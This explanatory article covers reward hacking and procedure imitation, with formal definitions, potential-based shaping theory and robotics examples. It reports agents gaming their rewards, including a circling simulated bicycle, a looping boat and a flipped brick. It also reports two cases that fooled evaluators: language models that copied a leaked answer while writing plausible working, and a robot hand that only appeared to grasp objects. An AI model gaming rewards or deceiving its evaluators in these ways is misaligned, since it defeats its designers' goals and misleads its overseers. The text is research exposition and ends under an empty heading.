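# Reward hacking and procedure imitation in agents whose steps are prescribed

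## Two ways of following the steps and missing the outcome

Reward hacking and procedure imitation are two failures of artificial agents whose designers prescribe the steps of a task as well as its goal. In reward hacking, the agent raises its measured reward in a way that does not serve the intended outcome, or harms it. In procedure imitation, the agent repeats the steps of a demonstrated or recorded procedure where they no longer lead to that outcome. Researchers have found one or the other in simulated vehicles, robot arms, driving systems and language models (networks trained to continue a text). In both cases the agent can look busy and competent, but the two failures arise from different kinds of training, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

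Suppose the owner of a household robot wants a dirty cup in the sink, and the designer has broken the job into steps: lift the cup, carry it to the sink, and set it down.

### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is a system that observes its situation, acts, and then observes again. Its policy is the rule, usually a trained network, by which it chooses the next action. After each action it receives a reward, which is just a number, and the return is the sum of those numbers over an episode, meaning one attempt at the task. Designers usually discount later rewards: a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The return is then

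$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 two steps away adds 0.81 to the return. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to raise its average return. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out how these terms apply to language models: the situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and $\gamma$ is nearly always 1, because texts end.

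### Why designers prescribe steps

The obvious choice is an outcome reward, given only when the cup is standing in the sink. This measures what the owner wants, but an untrained robot will hardly ever earn it. Suppose that random movement gets the robot through each of the three steps one time in a hundred. It then completes the job once in a million attempts, and until that happens every attempt scores zero, so the robot has nothing to learn from. Language models have the same problem. Yang and colleagues note that the chance of finding a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of reasoning steps.

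When the reward does come, it is a single number after hundreds of small movements, and it does not show which of them mattered. Some outcomes are also hard to check. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a robot that must find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The survey points out that successful washing motions do not establish that the cup is clean. Cleanliness has to be measured separately. Attempts by a real robot also use up time and equipment, and they sometimes break a cup.

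So designers tell the agent how to proceed. One way is to give a step reward for a single step or stage, such as lifting an object or reaching the sink, before anyone knows the result. Another is to have a person do the task while the robot records, then train the policy on the recordings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes these methods by whether the human expert judges the agent's behaviour or performs the task. Demonstrations work better when a skill is hard to describe; Gao and colleagues give the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Designers can also give agents built on language models a written procedure, a set of rules and ordered steps supplied as text along with the task. This requires no further training, and the designer can change the procedure quickly.

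Another reason to specify steps has more to do with honesty than speed. An agent can earn an outcome reward by the wrong method. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems in which the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's identification number. Models rewarded only for the final answer learned to copy the number while writing out plausible working. The paper argues that a reward that captured what the designers wanted would also verify that the reasoning was complete and sound. Process reward models, which score each step of a written solution, are an attempt at this.

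Yang and colleagues argue, on the other hand, that a single reward at the end gives the policy fewer things to exploit, and that every term a designer adds gives it another. Both points seem right, since rewarding steps can stop the policy from using the leaked answer but also give it something else to exploit.

### When a reward can be hacked

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each lift, 1 for arriving at the sink with the cup and 1 for setting it down there, which ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, doing the job gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A robot that lifts the cup, puts it back on the counter and lifts it again gets 1 on every other step, and its return is about 5.26 if it never stops. Training that raises the return will therefore favor repeated lifting over taking the cup to the sink.

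The designer might respond by paying 10 for the final step. The job now earns 10 and beats lifting. But at $\gamma = 0.99$, a common sort of value for long tasks, endless lifting is worth about 50 and the job about 12, so the repair holds or fails depending on a number the designer probably chose for other reasons. (Potential-based shaping, a more principled repair, takes back on the way down what it paid on the way up.)

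Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the phenomenon its first formal definition. They compare two reward functions: the proxy, which is the stand-in that the designer measures, and the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

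$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

The definition applies when some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the true reward is 1 for a cup in the sink and 0 for anything else, the robot that does the job scores 2.71 on the original proxy and 0.81 on the true reward. The robot that keeps lifting scores 5.26 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, so changing from the first policy to the second meets the definition.

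A proxy that only leaves things out can still be unsafe. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot and three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner is worse off. A proxy that values all rooms equally can also be safe or unsafe, depending on their true values. Rewarding each room with 1 is safe when the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not when the last is worth 3, because cleaning the two less valuable rooms then scores higher than cleaning the one that is worth more than both together.

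Even these safe cases depend on the robot having only a short list of options. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, a proxy that distinguishes between any policies is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does (leaving aside a true reward that gives every policy the same value). The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the agent may toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode, playing the best policy on heads and the worst on tails. Suppose the two rewards have the same best and worst policies, but some other policy is worth as much as a 60% chance of the best according to the proxy and a 40% chance according to the true reward. Then a fair coin does worse than that policy on the proxy and better on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. This can be avoided only if the percentages match for every policy, in which case the two rewards rank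 all policies the same way.

This makes nearly every step reward hackable, so knowing that a reward is hackable does little to predict whether a given training run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked, and they call their definition "arguably too strict". They cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising hand-built faulty proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

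Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a useful definition has to set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Their definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a reference policy under which proxy and true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose a reference robot delivers the cup on half its attempts, and its lifts and deliveries are correlated, so rewarding lifts looks sensible. A robot that lifts forever delivers nothing and falls below the threshold. If the best policy under the proxy merely lifted the cup twice before delivering it, that would be harmless and would not count as hacking. This definition seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by the term, while the stricter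 one explains why wording a reward carefully so rarely rules out hacking.

### What copying optimises

Reward hacking comes from maximising a reward, so one possible remedy is to do without a reward. Skalse and colleagues list imitation among the alternatives, though the idea predates their paper. *Imitation-based agent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes Paul Christiano's proposal for an AI that does, as nearly as it can, whatever a reference human would do. Such an AI might avoid goal-driven behaviour that the human would plainly never engage in. For example, no demonstrator lifts a cup forty times in a row, so a robot that copies demonstrators well will not do so either.

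The standard way of training such a robot is behaviour cloning: the policy learns to predict the action that the demonstrator took in each situation. As Gao and colleagues write it, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrations, *h* is what the robot has observed so far, *g* is its task, *a* is what the demonstrator did next, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the demonstrator's actions, averaged over the recorded moments.

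This formula has no term for whether the cup ends up in the sink. Swapping the notes on which recorded attempts succeeded would not change the loss. The formula also does not weight actions by their consequences. Suppose a recording has 100 moments, and at one of them the demonstrator closes the gripper on the cup. A policy that gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.01 at that moment and 0.9 at every other moment has an average loss of about 0.15. A policy that gives it 0.86 throughout has about the same loss, but the first policy will almost never take hold of the cup when it should.

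In practice a low loss often goes with success, but not reliably. Gao and colleagues cite the robomimic study, which compared six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks and found that low error on held-out demonstrations did not guarantee that the robot completed the task. This is partly because small errors accumulate. A slightly crooked grasp puts the robot in a position that no demonstrator was ever in and that its training did not cover, so its next action is worse. In the same study, though, copying human demonstrations was enough to solve tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison could not. Information about outcomes can also be added back. The survey reports that HIL-SERL, a system which begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then trains on a reward for success, raised mean success from 49.7% for its imitation baseline to 100%,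 although people also corrected the robot during training, so some of the gain must be due to their corrections.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows mathematically that a learner can match a demonstrator's reward without matching the demonstrator's actions. It also shows that, in its setting, maximum likelihood, the principle behind behaviour cloning, can fail to earn that reward where a different method succeeds.

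In the kitchen example, suppose that the cup stood beside the kettle in every recording. "Reach for the cup" and "reach for the spot beside the kettle" would then describe the same movement, and the loss would not distinguish between policies that had learned one rule or the other. If the cup is later left on the table, a robot that has learned the second rule closes its gripper on air beside the kettle, moves the empty gripper to the sink, and opens it there. Psychologists similarly distinguish imitation, which copies a demonstrator's actions, from emulation, which reproduces their results by any means. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (Call, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2005) studied this contrast in chimpanzees and children.

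Written procedures have the same loophole. An agent told to take the cup from beside the kettle can follow every line of the procedure without delivering anything.

### The test of a changed situation

A robot that copies movements and a robot that gets cups into sinks may behave identically while the cup stands beside the kettle, in which case watching won't distinguish them. We can distinguish them by changing the setup so that the prescribed steps no longer lead to the outcome. For example, if we move the cup to the table, we can see whether the robot repeats the same movements or still tries to get the cup into the sink.

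A robot that follows the outcome goes to the table, where the cup is, while one that has learned the recorded movement goes to the kettle. The robot rewarded for each lift will probably find the cup too, because its reward depended on lifting a real cup, but it will stand at the table and keep lifting it. The comparison is even clearer if the cup is already in the sink, because there is nothing left to do. Any robot that starts on the steps anyway shows what it learned in training, whether it takes the cup out to lift it or mimes the job at the counter.

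One failed grasp is weak evidence of procedure imitation, though. Gao and colleagues stress that a missed grasp does not show its cause, which could be an outdated estimate of the cup's position, the wrong grip for that cup, or a late movement. A robot that gropes about near the table and drops things is only performing the task badly. In procedure imitation, the robot repeats the old steps, more or less intact, in a place where they cannot work.

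*The Imitator Game* (2026) turns this kind of test into a graded benchmark for robots that learn from video. At the lowest level, the robot's scene is identical to the one in the demonstration, so a robot can score well just by replaying the demonstrated path. At the next level, the same objects are in different places, and the robot must take a different path to get the same result. At the highest of the four levels, the robot must carry over the demonstrator's intent.

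To test whether a language model got its correct answer from a number planted in the prompt as a hint, Wang and colleagues replaced the number with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. They consider this a stricter test than deleting the hint. When the flaw was in the scoring, such as a checker that accepted any negative number as correct, they kept the model's response and rescored it with a sound checker.

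All of these tests require the designer to guess what the behaviour depends on. A robot might find the cup wherever it is, then carry it to where the sink was in the recordings. A designer who moves the cup but not the sink will miss this.

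## A simulated bicycle rewarded for moving towards its goal

The robot that lifts a cup for ever is made up, but something very similar happened with a learning agent on a simulated bicycle nearly thirty years ago. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, gave the agent the task of keeping the bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. At each small step of simulated time, the agent received the state of the bicycle, such as the angle of the handlebars and the tilt of the frame, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. The goal was 1,000 metres away, according to Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues (2026) in *Path following and stabilization of a bicycle model using a reinforcement learning approach*.

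The agent learned with Sarsa(λ). It kept an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following its usual policy. After each action, it added the reward to the discounted estimate for its next state and action, and moved the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The parameter λ sets how much of each correction also goes to the preceding actions. Such an agent can learn to balance because it falls early and often, but it will hardly ever reach a goal a kilometre away by accident.

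Randløv and Alstrøm turned to shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology in which extra rewards guide the learner. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function favoured this behaviour. They also remarked that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle, so circling solved the balancing problem too.

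An example with invented numbers shows why circling is attractive. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000. If the agent instead rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it moves 60 metres closer to the goal on one half of each lap and 60 metres away on the other. Each lap therefore earns 60, so after seventeen laps the agent has earned more than it would have by riding to the goal, and it is no closer than when it started.

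*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports a similar failure in robot football. The designers had rewarded the robots for touching the ball, because possession matters in football. The robots learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as they could.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a racing boat in the game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that an agent that scored well would also finish the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20% more, on average, than human players.

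The bicycle, the footballers and the boat could all return without penalty to a position from which they had already earned a reward, and earn it again.

### Charging for the way back

Ng and colleagues' remedy is to give every state a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, which expresses roughly how promising the state is. The designer then rewards the change in potential from one state *s* to the next state *s'*:

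$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent receives *F* on top of the ordinary reward. If states nearer the goal have higher potential, moving towards the goal adds to the agent's reward, and moving away subtracts about as much.

The theorem is that adding *F* leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. The proof is short. Take any episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

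$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain in the sum. If the task never ends, the last term, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, shrinks to 0 as $N$ grows, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the end state to 0, for reasons given below. In both cases the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started.

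Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, since the difference in return between any two policies does not change. The shaped reward ranks all policies exactly as the outcome reward does, so under Skalse and colleagues' definition it is one of the very few proxies that an agent cannot hack with respect to that reward.

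Suppose the goal is five steps away, reaching it on the fifth step gives a reward of 10, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A naive designer adds a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and no penalty for a step away. Going straight to the goal then returns about 14.5, with 4.9 from the steps and 9.6 from the goal. Stepping forward and back forever gives a reward of 1 on every other step, for a return of $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 50.3. A more careful designer sets $\Phi$ equal to minus the distance to the goal. The starting potential is then −5, so shaping adds exactly 5 to the return of both policies.

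| Policy | 1 per forward step, γ = 0.99 | Potential-based, γ = 0.99 | 1 per forward step, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 14.5 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| Forward and back for ever | 50.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |

A loop can earn a small reward under potential-based shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against saying that it earns nothing, and this example supports the warning. The first step forward earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95, so the round trip is worth about 0.1 after discounting. An agent that never moves collects 0.05 on every step. In the long run, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 5 whether the agent loops, stays still or goes straight to the goal. The agent that goes straight to the goal gets its 5 sooner and also gets the 10 for reaching the goal.

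The last column of the table is worrying because the effect of the naive reward depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.95$, going straight to the goal is the best policy. Above about $\gamma = 0.956$, an agent next to the goal gets a higher return by stepping back and coming forward again than by finishing. A designer could test the naive reward at 0.95, find that it works, and keep it when a longer task calls for a higher discount factor. At 0.99, the agent gets the highest return, about 51.7, by walking to within one step of the goal and stepping back and forth there forever, though to an observer it would seem about to arrive.

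### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that if a step reward does not have the potential form, there is some environment and some outcome reward for which it makes a worse policy the best one. They write in the abstract that any other transformation *may* lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer assumes something more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe, but hardly counts as shaping.) The result is often quoted as "only potential-based rewards preserve the best policy", which is false if taken literally, as the naive reward at $\gamma = 0.95$ shows. A designer has to analyse their own task to find out whether a reward without the potential form would change the best policy there.

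Still, the converse is a good reason to distrust patches that look safe. One natural patch is to give each bonus only once, so that the agent can't collect it repeatedly by looping. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), on reward functions written by language models, points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route an agent prefers. In the five-step example, suppose the designer drops the step rewards and instead gives a single bonus of 1 for reaching a landmark one step behind the start. Turning back for it delays the goal by two steps, which reduces the agent's return by only 0.19, so the best policy is now to set off in the wrong direction. Bonuses that the agent can collect on every step are worse, since they can also make it worthwhile to delay finishing the task.

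### Where the episode stops

The term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ vanishes by itself only in a task that never ends. In a task that stops, it depends on where the agent finishes, and therefore on what the agent did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states that an agent can enter from the same place. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the current potential is 0, entering the first state gives a shaped reward of $1000\gamma$ and entering the second gives $100 + 10\gamma$. The agent should therefore choose the first state whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or roughly 0.1, as practically every discount factor in use is.

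Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move. This doesn't work, because the designer could have put the same lopsided potentials on the states just before the end. Setting the potential of the end state to zero does work, because the final move then cancels whatever potential the agent had built up, positive or negative. When $\Phi$ is minus the distance, the goal already has potential 0, which is one reason the five-step example comes out so neatly.

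Time limits are easier to overlook. Researchers often end training episodes after a fixed number of steps. The state where an episode is cut off counts as an end state, so its potential should be zero for that episode, though it can keep its ordinary potential in others. Ignoring this rule may not matter much if the limit is long. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), on a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps, bounds the leftover term by $\gamma^{324}$ times the largest potential, or about 4% of that potential at $\gamma = 0.99$.

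In the navigation task, an episode ends when the agent either reaches the goal or dies by stepping into lava. Under the rule, both end states have potential 0, so both episodes have the same discounted sum of shaping rewards, and only the task's own reward distinguishes success from death.

### How much the guarantee covers

The theorem concerns the best policy. An agent in training hasn't found that policy yet and may never find it, so a potential that leaves the best policy unchanged can still fail to help the agent learn, or even hinder it.

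With a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal earns 0.5 immediately by stepping into the lava, because its negative potential resets to zero. A step towards the goal earns at most about 0.12. An agent that survives will collect the same total over the whole episode in smaller amounts, but an agent at the start of training has not yet learned to predict those later rewards.

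Müller and Kudenko (2025) study this problem in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They build on Eric Wiewiora's 2003 result that, for a fixed potential, shaping is equivalent to adding $\Phi$ to the agent's initial estimates and then training it on the original reward. How much shaping helps therefore depends on what those estimates were before $\Phi$ was added.

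Their first experiment uses the best possible potential for guiding the agent. The agent must cross a 25-by-25 grid, and the potential of each square is the return that a perfect policy would earn from there. A correct move then has a shaped reward of exactly 0, and a wrong move has a negative one. When all the estimates started at 0, the agent learned quickly, and starting them at 0.01 made its performance steadier. When they started at 1 or −1, the agent failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 training steps.

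The reason lies in the first update. Müller and Kudenko use Q-learning, a close relative of Sarsa that looks ahead to the best next action instead of the one the agent actually takes. Before training, every estimate has the same value, $Q_{\text{init}}$. When the agent tries an action for the first time, the estimate for that action rises only if

$$R' > (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}},$$

where $R'$ is the ordinary reward plus the shaping reward. If the estimates start too high, even correct moves lower them, and the agent has to try every action in every square, perhaps several times, before it can tell which are good. If they start too low, almost any move raises its own estimate above those of the untried ones, and the agent keeps repeating whatever wrong turn it happened to take first.

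The size of the potential matters in much the same way. In the five-step example, suppose the designer sets $\Phi$ to 12 minus the distance, except at the goal, where it stays at 0. By the theorem, this potential is as good as the earlier one. But one step from the goal the potential is 11, so moving to the goal earns 10 − 11 = −1, while standing still earns −0.11. An agent whose estimates start at zero will at first lower its estimate for moving to the goal more than its estimate for standing still. Müller and Kudenko derive bounds on the potential that prevent this. When estimates start at zero and only reaching the goal is rewarded, the potential should lie between zero and that reward.

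As a correction, they also propose adding the constant $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every state except the end states, which adds $b$ to the reward of every step that does not end the episode. The designer can choose $b$ to cancel the mismatch between the ordinary rewards and the initial estimates. On a grid where only reaching the goal earned a reward, they tried initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1, and in each case only the matching constant let the agent find the best route within 250,000 steps.

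A second version of the grid gave the agent a reward of −1 for every move, and the correction had a side effect. With estimates starting at zero and $\gamma = 0.95$, cancelling this penalty means lowering every potential by 20, except at end states, where it stays at zero. Any ending therefore brings an extra reward of about 20, even when the episode ends because time runs out after 250 steps. Some runs found the goal quickly, but others got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out.

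The constant also mattered when a neural network supplied the estimates. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the potential was the car's speed and each step carried a penalty of 1. Of the constants that Müller and Kudenko tried, only 0 and 1 produced agents that reliably got out, and 1, which cancels the penalty, did best. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and receives a reward of 1 per step, any constant above zero kept performance close to nothing. According to the theorem, the constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but in these experiments it determined whether the agent learned the task at all. This seems to me the most important practical limit on the theorem.

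Robot builders value the guarantee for a different reason, which is that it saves them some tuning. In *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer*, Syarubany, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to kick a ball with 50 reward terms, many of which had weights that traded stability against the quality of the kick. Their ordinary rewards for copying a human kick faded to almost nothing as the robot began to topple, just when guidance mattered most. They added a potential that measures how far the robot is from losing its balance, and could give it a large weight without making overly cautious behaviour optimal. For humanoid walking, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed, but much less sensitivity to the scale of the rewards.

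The designer still has to choose a sensible potential. The ideal potential for each state is the return that the best policy would earn from it, but a designer who knew those returns would not need to train an agent. Ng and colleagues used rough guesses instead. On a grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time, they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of moves remaining, and used minus that number as the potential. For a harder version, in which the agent must pick up numbered flags in order, they estimated the length of the whole trip and raised the potential by a fifth of that estimate with each flag. This rewards the agent for completing each stage without letting it gain by repeating stages.

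People can often more easily tell a learner to turn right here than put a number on every situation it might meet. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the agent could learn a potential from arbitrary advice while it trained. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a mistake in the proof and showed that bad advice could change the best policy. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer made learning faster. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, gradually reducing the bias to zero during training.

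The designer must also get the outcome reward right, since potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under that reward, mistakes included. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) fairly describes the targets in OpenAI's boat race as shaping that was not potential-based, but converting them into a potential would not have got the boat round the course. CoastRunners does not directly reward progress along the track, so if the targets had contributed the same amount under every policy, the agent would have had no reason to prefer racing to circling, or to drifting with the engine off. Müller and Kudenko make the general point that the incentive to finish at the goal has to come from the original reward. OpenAI's researchers had hoped the score would measure finishing the race, but they would have had to write a reward for it.

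## Robot arms and walking robots rewarded for each stage of a task

A reward for finishing might have got OpenAI's boat round the course, but in a long task an untrained agent may never earn it. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm did not learn the task when it was rewarded only for stacking the brick.

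They therefore added rewards for the stages on the way, which the arm received on every step that met the condition.

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fingertips close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp and lift | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | First brick stacked on the second | 1 |

Lifting and grasping shared a reward because a brick 3 cm above the table, they reasoned, had to be in the gripper.

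With rewards for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the reward for reaching made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it still did not learn to stack. The reward that worked also had two parts that increased smoothly. One rose from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the first brick, and the other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried that brick towards its place on the second. The trained arm stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

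One failure Popov and colleagues describe from designing the reward is an arm that would not stack because it would lose the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Stacking earns more overall, since the arm loses 2.5 over ten steps without the grasping reward and more than recovers it in four steps with the bricks stacked. But an arm that has never stacked anything has only learned that letting go lowers its reward. The second smooth part of the reward encourages it to carry the brick to the right place, where it is more likely to stack it by accident.

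None of these rewards is potential-based, since they depend on the state the robot is in and not on the change from one state to the next. An arm still does better to stack the brick than to hold it just above its place. Holding it there would give nearly 0.5 per step, but stacking doesn't end the attempt, so the arm gets 1 per step from then until time runs out. The household robot that lifted its cup forever had the opposite incentive, because putting the cup in the sink ended its rewards.

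### The flipped brick

In another failure, the arm turned the brick over and left it on the table. Popov and colleagues say only that they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the brick's underside. The height of the underside is a good measure of how far the arm has lifted an upright brick, but turning the brick over also raises its underside, so the arm got the reward for a lift without lifting anything.

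Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of a stacked brick would require its top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions. Even a correct test for grasping would not have been enough, because in some runs the arm held the brick securely in a way that made stacking impossible.

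Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without stage rewards. They started each attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm sometimes began with the brick almost in place. Rewarded only for stacking the bricks, the arm learned the task within a million steps in every run. This method removes the loophole, but it requires a controller or a person who can already do the task.

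### Posture rewards for a running robot

Running has no final stage, and designers of running robots mostly use step rewards to encourage good posture. Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested such rewards in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), using a simulated MIT Humanoid that had to run and turn at commanded speeds. One group of robots trained only on a basic reward covering speed, smooth movement and not falling. A second group also received direct rewards for keeping the torso upright, the body 0.6 metres above the ground and the legs symmetrical. A third group received the basic reward and the same three posture rewards in potential-based form, which rewards improvements in posture. Each group had ten training runs.

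All three groups learned to run about equally well. The potential-based group learned slightly faster and earned slightly more of the basic reward. Its runs also varied less, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for direct rewards and 2.0 for the basic reward alone. Adding either kind of posture reward stopped the robots from running with their legs turned inward, which had made those trained on the basic reward alone unreliable in fast turns.

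The larger difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one posture reward at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. With heavy direct rewards, the robots kept the posture but ran worse. The reward for an upright torso hurt running most, since a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. Performance was far less sensitive to the weights of the potential-based rewards. Even at the tuned weights, the direct group ran with its body at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height the designers had picked by hand and meant only as a hint, while the potential-based group settled at 0.639.

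However, the benchmark does not quite test the theorem. Discounting the potentials made learning unstable, so Jeon and colleagues rewarded the plain difference between consecutive posture scores, and the theorem's guarantee technically does not cover this reward.

### A hand in front of the camera

A designer who doesn't trust a reward formula can ask people to judge the agent's behavior instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A model learns a reward function that fits these choices, and the agent trains on that function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

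The same method failed on a grasping task. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the raters preferred those clips. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

The formula for the brick task was wrong, and anyone watching would have seen that the flipped brick was still on the table. In the grasping task, the raters were correctly looking for a grasp, but the camera angle misled them because they couldn't see whether the fingers were touching the object. The brick task needed a better formula, whereas the raters needed better depth cues.

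### How a network scores progress from video

People cannot watch every attempt, and formulas like the one for the brick require the exact position of every object. Robot researchers have therefore turned to neural networks that estimate from video how much of the task is complete. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use such networks to evaluate robot behaviour.

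A simple way to train a network to judge progress is to use time as the measure. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, label frame *t* of a successful demonstration *T* frames long with *t/T*, so the halfway frame gets 0.5. The network reads the instruction and the frames so far, and learns to predict the label. From these examples alone, it would learn little more than to give later frames higher values. They therefore also train it on clips that run partly backwards, with falling labels, and on clips paired with an instruction for some other task, labelled 0. They also train it to pick the better of two attempts, which lets it learn from failures that nobody has scored. In their robot-learning experiments, Robometer gave success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative.

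Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, train a network to compare a "before" picture with an "after" picture. If progress was *p* before and is *q* after, the network should output

$$H = \frac{q-p}{1-p}\ \text{ if } q \ge p, \qquad H = \frac{q-p}{p}\ \text{ if } q < p.$$

Going from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining progress, so *H* is 0.5. Falling from 0.7 to 0.35 loses half of the progress made, so *H* is −0.5. A program can chain these outputs into a running score that stays between 0 and 1.

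Chaining also accumulates mistakes. Suppose each lift of an object counts as half the remaining progress, and the gripper hides the object from the camera whenever it falls. Over five lifts and unnoticed drops, the score would rise to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.94 and 0.97, even though the object ended up back on the table. To guard against this drift, Tan and colleagues average the chained score with two others, one from comparing the current picture with the starting picture and one from comparing it with a picture of the goal. On three real tasks, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 70.0% when they used the chained score alone.

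### Holding a pose that scores well

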